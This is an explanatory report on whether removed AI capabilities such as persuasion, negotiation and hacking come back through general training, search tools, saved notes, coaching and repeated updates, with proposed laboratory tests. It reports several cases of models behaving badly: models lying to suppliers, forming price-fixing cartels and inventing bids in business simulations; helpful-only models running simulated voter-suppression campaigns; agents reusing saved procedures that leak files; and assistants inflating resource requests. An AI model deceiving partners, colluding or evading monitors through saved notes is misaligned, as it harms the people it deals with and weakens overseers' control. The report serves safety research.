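Strategic skill is the ability to plan with or against other agents who respond to the plan. Tests usually score a result, such as the money a model has earned by the end of a simulated year.

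### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Roger's list of information to remove includes known persuasion strategies, but these seem to contribute little to a model's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They told the models to use one of eight approaches. Giving facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Two established techniques did worse than that instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

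Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the claims cause the persuasion, a developer could remove this ability only by making the model worse at producing relevant facts quickly, which is a large part of a research assistant's job.

Larger models were also more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same chat training, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute made them 1.8 points more persuasive. But later training could matter more than size. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed only in their later training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison, slightly more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

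The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. One possible cause of the increase is training on human approval, since people may prefer answers that convince them. OpenAI may not have intended to make the model more persuasive. If so, an ordinary update raised its persuasive skill by more than a third, which suggests that updates to a research assistant could do the same.

The team also tried to train for persuasion directly. Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. Another method was to train a separate model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the team sent the reply with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points and made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

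The second method didn't change the chatbot's weights, so the chatbot must already have been producing the more persuasive replies some of the time. Reinforcement learning works well on skills that appear in some attempts but not all. If a laboratory rewarded its assistant whenever colleagues accepted a proposal, training could make persuasive replies more common even if nobody intended to teach persuasion.

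The gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's. When the newer model was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a large Llama model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts. Training a research assistant to be accurate would therefore probably not make it much less persuasive.

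### Debate champions and canvassers

*This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time, so it was about as good as its opponents. Later models have done better, although on a different measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. Each persuader discussed British policy with members of the public in text conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes.

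The human debaters had considerable advantages. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models were instructed to argue from information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 study.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
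|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual in any of these groups had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The lead in the last row uses only the AI's conversations from the coaching study, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

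The models' advantage came largely from speed and length. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited its replies to the debaters' length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

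The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies they made four or five in total. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters did something else well or each of their claims was more persuasive.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

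These effects faded. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring in a laboratory, where a colleague may approve a risky experiment within an afternoon and may talk to the assistant again the next day.

### An assistant that argues its case

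A research assistant gathers findings, arranges them into an argument and answers objections. If the volume of relevant facts is what persuades people, training an assistant on this work also trains it to persuade. Even if knowledge of every named persuasion technique had been removed from an assistant, it could still write a long, well-supported case for its own proposal within seconds.

Reviewers are probably harder to persuade than members of the public because they know the subject and can often rerun the code. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over humans was smaller with participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 with those who knew less). But whether participants thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. A reviewer who receives dozens of claims about an unfamiliar experiment may not be much better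 at spotting false ones without checking them.

A laboratory could limit the length of the assistant's messages instead of trying to remove its skill at persuasion. For example, when the assistant asks for permission to do something, the laboratory could allow it 50 words and a link to the evidence. Further training can't undo this limit because it isn't in the weights. However, the slowed AI still shifted opinion by nearly ten points, so short messages would remove the assistant's advantage over skilled people but leave it about as persuasive as an elite debater.

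### Ability without willingness

A model can be good at persuasion and still refuse to use it. Anthropic measures skill and willingness separately in a test of online influence campaigns, and it made the test harder for the release of Opus 5. The model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social networks. One scenario aims to discourage support and turnout for a candidate, and the other aims to inflame divisions between groups. The model has to find phone numbers and email addresses for its accounts, keep posting despite bans and rate limits, and sometimes adapt when its operator changes the goal halfway through.

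The fully trained models refused, so Anthropic measured ability by testing "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. The scores below are out of 32 points, and each is the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
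| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |

Opus 5 scored higher than the older Opus model in both scenarios and about level with Mythos 5, though it was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits. Anthropic still judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction to run a real campaign. The score differences are small given only eight attempts. No real person read the posts, so the test measures how well a model organises a campaign more than how well it changes minds.

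Developers don't want their models to refuse all persuasive tasks. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness includes requests for persuasive essays, and the company considers it an improvement that Opus 5 more often puts equal effort into opposing sides. A research assistant would have to argue for a grant proposal or defend a paper. If it were trained to refuse only harmful persuasion, it would still get plenty of practice at the permitted kind.

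### Dropping the business training

The closest case to a removal of strategic skill is the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that try to exploit it. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that the training had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour.

The effect showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation made by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final balance. It must choose products, set prices and negotiate with suppliers by email. According to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation also includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds.

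| Model | Balance at maximum effort | Balance at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |
| Change | −73% | −27% |

The result depends heavily on effort, which is how much reasoning the model may write. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at maximum effort as at high effort. The extra reasoning filled its working memory faster, so it replaced its history with summaries more than twice as often and probably forgot more. Much of the 73% drop at maximum effort may therefore come from lost memory. The 27% drop at high effort is a safer estimate of the effect of dropping the training, though other differences between the models could have contributed.

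Opus 4.8's mistakes suggest weaker strategic skill. It sent fraudulent suppliers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left its machine mostly empty and kept charging more than its competitors after sales had stopped. These last two mistakes are failures of management as much as of strategy.

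Some of the difference in negotiation may come from willingness rather than skill. A model that won't bluff will probably pay suppliers more, even if it knows how to bluff. Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in several earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined some price-fixing agreements. But refusing to lie doesn't explain why it paid scammers. Anthropic could separate willingness from skill by running the simulation with a helpful-only version of the model, as it does for influence campaigns.

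Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's other tests and on most of the hacking tests. If strategic skill simply followed general ability, Opus 4.8's earnings should have risen. But earnings also depend on the tools a model has. In Project Vend, where Claude runs real shops, results improved after Anthropic made changes to the setup, including giving the model software to keep track of customers.

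### Later models

Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, regained some of the dishonesty but not the earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level. Changing the effort level made little difference, so the memory problem that hurt Opus 4.8 probably doesn't explain Fable 5's lower earnings.

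Fable 5 was more capable overall than Opus 4.7 but earned less, which is the best evidence here that strategic skill needs its own practice. Its tactics also show that a model can become more willing to deceive without becoming better at business. Improving at business may not require more deception, either. In a version of the test where models compete with each other, GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and never accepted an offer to fix prices, although there were only five runs.

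Opus 5 then achieved a record average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which also reports that the model invented bids from suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street. The models began coordinating their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested.

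Opus 5's balance is slightly higher than Opus 4.7's best, but Opus 5 earned it against two competing models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In May, two months before Opus 5 came out, Anthropic wrote that it was working on new training meant to improve business skill while keeping the model honest. It is unclear whether Opus 5 had that training. If it did, its earnings show only that the training worked. Otherwise, strategic skill came back within two months through general improvement, much as hacking skill grew.

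### Research work that rewards strategy

A research assistant could practise strategy without running a business, for example by dividing a project among several agents. It has to predict what each agent can do, decide whose results to trust and change the plan when one of them fails. Anthropic already tests its models on searches and programming tasks shared among agents. Such tasks are mostly practice in cooperation, but learning to spot another agent's bad results might also help a model spot a dishonest supplier.

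Competition for computing time would give assistants more direct practice against others. Suppose several assistants share a cluster, and training rewards each one for its own project's results. An assistant that exaggerates how urgent its job is, or asks for twice the machines it needs, may get to run more experiments and earn a higher reward. Reinforcement learning would then make exaggeration more common, even though the training included no negotiation exercises. The laboratory could avoid this by giving every project a fixed share of the machines or by rewarding the assistants for their combined results.

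Such practice may be fairly limited for now, since OpenAI's researchers still delegated very little high-level planning to their agents in August. This would change if laboratories let agents choose projects and bargain over resources.

### General ability or separate practice

The case that these skills come with general ability is strongest for persuasion. Larger models were more persuasive even when their chat training was identical, and they seem to persuade people by rapidly supplying relevant facts, which research training makes them better at. A laboratory should probably expect persuasiveness to return, or never to be removed at all, unless it is willing to make its assistant worse at explaining evidence.

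The evidence suggests that strategic skill depends more on separate practice than on general ability. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were strong general models, but they earned less than Opus 4.7, which had the business training. One possible reason is that ordinary assistant training rewards a model for trusting people and going along with reasonable requests. Those habits are useful with colleagues but make the model easier to scam, and more skill at mathematics or code wouldn't necessarily correct them.

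The two explanations are compatible. General training may give a model most of the parts of strategic skill, such as planning and predicting how others will respond, while a little practice teaches it when to use them. If so, leaving out the practice would hold the skill back only until some research task provided that practice, and the password-lock experiments suggest that very little might be enough.

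Anthropic could test this cheaply by fine-tuning a copy of Opus 4.8 on a few dozen successful negotiations and running Vending-Bench again. If its earnings quickly returned to Opus 4.7's level, that would suggest the model had never lost the skill. A second copy, trained for the same number of steps on mathematics and code, would show whether reasoning practice alone improves negotiation. Testing the first copy on mathematics would show whether negotiation practice also improves reasoning. If it does, laboratories would have a reason to train research assistants on negotiation and games even if they didn't need them to negotiate.

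## Learning on the job: reasoning, documents, notes and repeated updates

A research assistant can also regain a removed skill while it works, without further training. It might work the skill out, read about it, or find it in notes it saved weeks earlier. If the laboratory later trains the assistant on records of its own work, what it picked up can enter its weights too.

### What removal cannot prevent

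In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger describes two kinds of ability that he doesn't expect removal to deal with. One is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. He imagines a developer who wants a model to help students with capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in hacking, but not to help criminals attack real computers. Students and criminals need the same knowledge, and the developer usually can't tell which of them is asking.

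The same problem arises with research assistants, even when no criminals are involved. An assistant that knows how to trace a crash to a memory error can apply that knowledge to a program its developers told it to leave alone. A test for relearning would not detect this, because no removed skill has come back.

The other ability is rediscovering removed information, or learning it from the context (the text the model is processing). Roger would rely on monitoring and similar defences against this, and he expects the problem to grow as AIs become more powerful. He thinks removal could still help when AIs first become both very useful and very dangerous, but not against radically superintelligent systems.

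### Rebuilding an algorithm

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of rediscovery. They gave three small models programming problems that called for one of 20 algorithms the models had unlearned. Each model received the task either alone, with a hint at the general idea, or with a step-by-step description. For Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, the hint was to split each matrix into quarters and look for a way to use fewer than eight multiplications, while the step-by-step description listed the seven products to compute.

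Without hints, each model rebuilt between 30% and 55% of the 20 algorithms at least once, and nine were never rebuilt by any model. With step-by-step hints, each model rebuilt between 80% and 100%.

Simpler algorithms came back more easily. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered ten algorithms, the strongest model rebuilt Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor in 65% of trials without a hint. It never rebuilt Strassen's method or KMP, a fast way of searching text. A hint that gave only the general idea raised the same model's success rate from zero to 88% on an algorithm that finds the majority item in a list. A research assistant could get a hint like that from one sentence in a paper or a colleague's message.

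The earlier version also describes a model rediscovering Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, after it had been removed. The model retained a slower related algorithm, Bellman-Ford, but identified that it would take too long. Its first program ran out of time. In round 10, its program scanned a plain list for the nearest unvisited point, which is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, but a bug produced wrong answers. The model fixed the bug in the next round. In another attempt, it had still not solved the problem after 30 rounds.

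The model may have partly remembered Dijkstra's algorithm. In the current version, between 18% and 28% of the unlearned models' answers to direct questions still revealed it, so it was removed less thoroughly than most of the other algorithms. The failures are also hard to interpret because unlearning damaged the models' reasoning. Removing a single algorithm lowered the largest model's score on competition mathematics from 82% to 68% on average. With their reasoning intact, the models might have recovered some of the nine algorithms.

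But unlearning didn't stop the models from following instructions. With step-by-step hints, one unlearned model rebuilt a method for reversing a text-compression step in 37.5% of trials, compared with 0.8% for the original model. So an assistant that can't recall a technique may still be able to use a written description of it.

Zhao and colleagues also tried suppressing only the words related to an algorithm's name, without unlearning anything. Across four models, the average success rate fell by 23 points. The models could still solve most of the problems, but some algorithms were apparently much harder to retrieve without the name. Unlearning may work partly by breaking the link between an algorithm and its name. If so, a document that describes the technique under another name could help a model find it again.

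The earlier version includes a trial of reinforcement learning at test time, in which the researchers updated the model's weights while it worked on a problem. They trained it for up to 30 steps on each of eight variants of the Strassen task, with the step-by-step hint. The model had produced no correct program before this training, and afterwards it had one for five of the eight variants. Either its successes had been too rare to show up in 128 earlier trials, or the training rewarded partial progress. The same treatment produced no correct program for the majority algorithm without a hint, or for a method of finding palindromes with a general hint. Reinforcement learning helped with a technique that the prompt had already explained, but it didn't supply the missing idea in these two cases.

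### From small models to systems that prove theorems

By late 2026, the leading laboratories' systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had not yet proved. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems can work out long arguments without retrieving them. The nine failures of models with at most 12 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence of what such a system could rebuild. Most of the 20 algorithms are now standard teaching material, and rediscovering one is probably easier than solving a famous open problem.

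The comparison somewhat understates how hard it is to recover a removed skill, though. A system working on an open theorem can use everything mathematicians already know, while an assistant with a removed skill lacks some of the standard tools. The assistant may also have much less computing time in an ordinary work session. Nobody has published a test in which a frontier system lost a well-known method and then had to rediscover it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to larger models or other subjects.

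Skills also differ in how much an assistant can work out by reasoning. A strong programmer who had never heard of buffer overflows could discover them by asking what happens when a program writes past the end of its memory. An assistant could do the same, and check the idea immediately by running code. General strategy is similar, since much of it follows from asking what the other side wants. But reasoning alone can't reveal which software version a particular server runs, or how a dangerous virus behaves in a laboratory animal. The server's version is easy to look up from inside the network, whereas learning about the virus requires experiments or papers.

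This suggests that reasoning will undo removal most easily in hacking and strategy, two of the skills that developers would most like to remove from research assistants. The Dijkstra example gives some support to Roger's reliance on monitoring, because anyone reading the model's reasoning could have seen the idea develop over 11 rounds. But an assistant that saves the finished method can start its next session from there, leaving much less reasoning for a monitor to catch.

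### Reading the answer

Research assistants usually have search tools, and looking something up is easier than rediscovering it. Shumailov and colleagues warned that text in the prompt could restore unlearned knowledge. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unlearned knowledge an assistant recovers when it can fetch the text itself. The researchers used NPO to make small models unlearn facts about public figures and the contents of copyrighted books, then gave the models search and retrieval tools.

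| Removed material | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

Tools restored 71% of the lost score for the books without any change to the weights. For the public figures, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model did from memory. The original scored 74.6 when it also had tools. Unlearning therefore lowered the score by 13 points when the models answered from memory, but by only six when they could search.

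Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to discourage the search. In simulated tool environments, the model lost points for looking up removed facts, lost more for revealing them, and earned the full reward for refusing. The score on public figures fell from 68.6 to 47.5. But like refusal training, this method teaches the model to avoid certain searches and answers, so it reduces the model's willingness more than its ability. Later training could plausibly weaken this avoidance in the same way. The model also has to recognise a forbidden topic to avoid it, which is easier for a named celebrity than for a useful trick in a server manual.

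Poor tool use can make a removal look stronger than it is. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models with 8 billion parameters a search tool after the models had unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors. With the tool, average scores on the forgotten authors fell from 29.7% to 12.9%, but scores on the authors the models were supposed to remember fell about as far. One model often returned nothing. A laboratory testing an assistant with a badly designed search tool could wrongly conclude that tools were harmless.

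The O'Brien team's models, which were trained on filtered data, could still use hazardous text placed in the prompt. Filtering everything an assistant reads may be impractical, however, because a research assistant needs manuals, source code and vulnerability reports to do its job. The laboratory has more control over what the assistant keeps after reading.

### Notes and skill libraries

Many assistants save notes between sessions. Some also keep a skill library, a collection of written procedures that they retrieve for similar tasks. According to *Skill-V* (2026), agents add skills to existing libraries mainly after failing at a task, and they rarely check the old ones. An assistant without hacking skills would fail at some tasks that require them, and would then write down whatever eventually worked.

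Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, use the term "backflow" for when removed information survives in a stored note, the assistant retrieves and uses the note, and the information then enters new notes or the next weight update. They propose cleaning the memory before changing the weights, so that the assistant doesn't relearn the information from its own notes. Their system also records which original notes each summary came from, so it can delete anything based only on the removed material and keep summaries that have other sources. This works for a patient's records, where somebody can list what to delete. To remove a skill such as hacking, a laboratory would have to decide which of thousands of debugging notes count as part of it.

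There is still little direct evidence that notes restore unlearned knowledge. When Lin and colleagues gave their unlearned models a memory store, scores on the forgotten authors rose in five of six cases, in one of them from 16.8% to 30.1%. The store held no record of those authors, so the models can't have read the answers there. The scores alone don't show why they rose. The notes on other authors may have shown the models how to phrase an answer, which would raise a score based on shared words. They may also have revived the forgotten facts, as training on similar questions about other authors did for Yoon and colleagues.

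Other experiments show how strongly saved procedures affect later work, although none of them removed a skill first. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran agents such as Claude Code and Codex, all using the same underlying model, through series of 21 tasks. They wiped everything between tasks except the skill library. Each series had nine malicious tasks, nine related but harmless ones, and three final harmless tasks in a new session. In one example, a user asks the agent to add to a code repository a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs one that leaks the files.

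Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing skills, or saved procedures. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session as a result. Malicious tasks had supplied the unsafe procedures, so these rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary research. But the results show that a procedure can outlast the conversation that produced it and be used again without anyone asking for it. With one of the agents, checking skills when it wrote them and again when it retrieved them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

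Notes from ordinary tasks can change an agent's behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a large coding model write down strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. They then asked it for harmful code with those strategies in its context. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% before. Telling the model to treat the notes only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. The model could already program well, so the strategies probably made it more willing to write malicious code rather than teaching it how. After a shallow removal, which Roger compared to refusal training, similar notes might be enough to bring a hidden skill back into use.

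Rare rediscoveries of a removed technique matter more when assistants share a library of notes. Suppose an assistant rediscovers the technique in one session out of a thousand, and a laboratory runs a thousand sessions a day. If each assistant keeps its own notes, most never learn the technique. If they all write to one library, and every successful session saves what it found, the library has a 63% chance of containing the technique by the end of the first day and a 99% chance by the end of the fifth. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, similarly contrasts bad skills, which can spread through a shared library, with bad weight updates, which developers can roll back.

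People can read and delete an assistant's notes, which they can't do with weights. A laboratory could require approval for new entries in a shared library of notes, or start each project with an empty one. Either measure would slow the work somewhat, but further training can't undo it.

### Being taught

An assistant also learns from the people and models that correct it. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted to create an artificial beginner that students could practise teaching. They took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that correctly answered about 85% of their multiple-choice questions on Python, and made it unlearn up to half of the questions on the main topics. With the heaviest unlearning, its accuracy fell below 50%.

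A stronger model then coached the beginner. When the beginner got a question wrong, the coach explained the mistake, and the researchers fine-tuned the beginner on the conversation before it tried again. In one case, the beginner answered that programmers link a new error to the original one to hide the original from attackers. After coaching, it correctly explained that the link keeps both errors visible for debugging.

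The coaching recovered some of the lost knowledge at every level of unlearning, but no model fully regained its original accuracy. Models that had unlearned 10% of the questions started to improve within a few rounds, while those that had unlearned 30% or 50% stayed at low accuracy for much longer. Song, Guo and Lin describe the result as recovery, but they didn't coach, for comparison, a model that had never known Python, so some of the improvement may have been new learning. The beginner also retried the questions the coach had just explained, which made it easier to improve during the conversations.

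An assistant in a laboratory gets similar coaching from code reviews, bug reports and more capable models. If a reviewer explains why some code is exploitable, the explanation stays in the assistant's context for that session. It enters the weights only if the laboratory later trains on the conversation. Such conversations are attractive training data because they contain a mistake, an explanation and a corrected answer. A laboratory could exclude its security discussions from training, but it would lose some of the most useful corrections.

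### Many small updates

Training a model repeatedly on its own work is a form of continual learning. Leading developers have disclosed little about how much they did this with research assistants in 2026. Outsiders mostly see separate releases, such as Anthropic's Opus models, and can't tell whether each one started from the previous one's weights. Updates inside a laboratory could be much more frequent.

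The closest experiments concern safety behaviour. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model trains by solving coding problems it invents. They continued the training for 200 steps and tested the model's safety every ten steps. Safety gradually declined throughout the run, even when the model's own training data contained nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

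A removal could wear away in the same gradual manner. As a rough illustration, suppose each update undoes a share q of whatever part of the removal is still in place. Then

recovered fraction after n updates = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each weekly update restores 3% of the remaining loss (q = 3%), 31% of the original loss is recovered after 12 updates and 55% after 26. For example, RMU lowered the Zephyr model's cybersecurity score by 15.8 points, to 28.2%. The first update would restore about half a point, and each later one would restore less. Sampling error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.4 points, so none of these weekly changes could be distinguished from noise. After half a year, however, the score would be almost 37%.

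Real training won't follow the formula exactly. A thorough removal would have a q close to zero, and further training can also suppress knowledge again after reviving it, as happened with the book titles in Hu and colleagues' study.

Some tests fail to show the build-up even when the gains are larger. For example, an assistant's reliability on each step of a ten-step attack might rise by two percentage points a week.

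| Week | Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 90% | 34.9% |

A laboratory that counted only complete attacks would see almost none for ten weeks and then a rapid rise, even though the underlying skill had improved at a constant rate.

Training methods that look for a model's weaknesses could make removed capabilities return faster. The computer-use agent SEAgent, which Shao and colleagues also tested, finds the steps at which it recently failed and concentrates its training on them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a related method for coding agents, which turns records of their work into training tasks aimed at their weak points. Such systems treat a removed skill like any other weakness, so if an assistant keeps failing because it can't get a program to crash in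 a controlled way, the system will generate more practice at that. A developer who wants a removal to last would need to tell the system which weaknesses not to train.

Notes can change behaviour much more suddenly than weight updates. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past conversations. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, apparently because it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings. One successful workaround in a research assistant's notes might have a similar effect. If the assistant is tested only when its weights are updated, the change could go unnoticed until the next update.

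### Testing after each update

After each update, the laboratory should compare the assistant with the version from just after the removal, as well as with last week's version. In the Zephyr illustration, every weekly comparison would look harmless, but the comparison with the starting point would show a rise of almost five points by week 12. The laboratory would also have to score each step of an attack separately, to detect progress before the assistant can complete the whole attack.

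Testing only the weights could miss a skill stored in the notes. The laboratory could run the same tasks with the old weights and the new weights, each with an empty library of notes and with the current one. If both runs with the current library improve and the others don't, deleting notes should solve the problem. If the new weights do better than the old ones with an empty library, training has brought the skill back or taught it afresh. If only the new weights with the current library improve, the assistant has probably become better at using its notes.

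The three levels of hints that Zhao and colleagues used would make a good early warning. A laboratory could record how much help the assistant needs to carry out a removed technique. An assistant that needed a full description in March and only a general idea in June is closer to regaining the skill, even if it still fails without help. The laboratory could also briefly fine-tune a spare copy each month and treat a fall in the number of steps needed to relearn the skill as a second warning.

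If the scores rise, the laboratory can reapply the removal, as McKinney and colleagues did after retraining. But it would have to clean the notes and the stored training conversations first, as Wang and colleagues recommend, or the next update could restore the skill. Running all these tests every week on long research tasks would be expensive. The laboratory could save money by testing the separate steps weekly and running the rest before each major version, with an extra check whenever someone adds a security-related procedure to a shared library.
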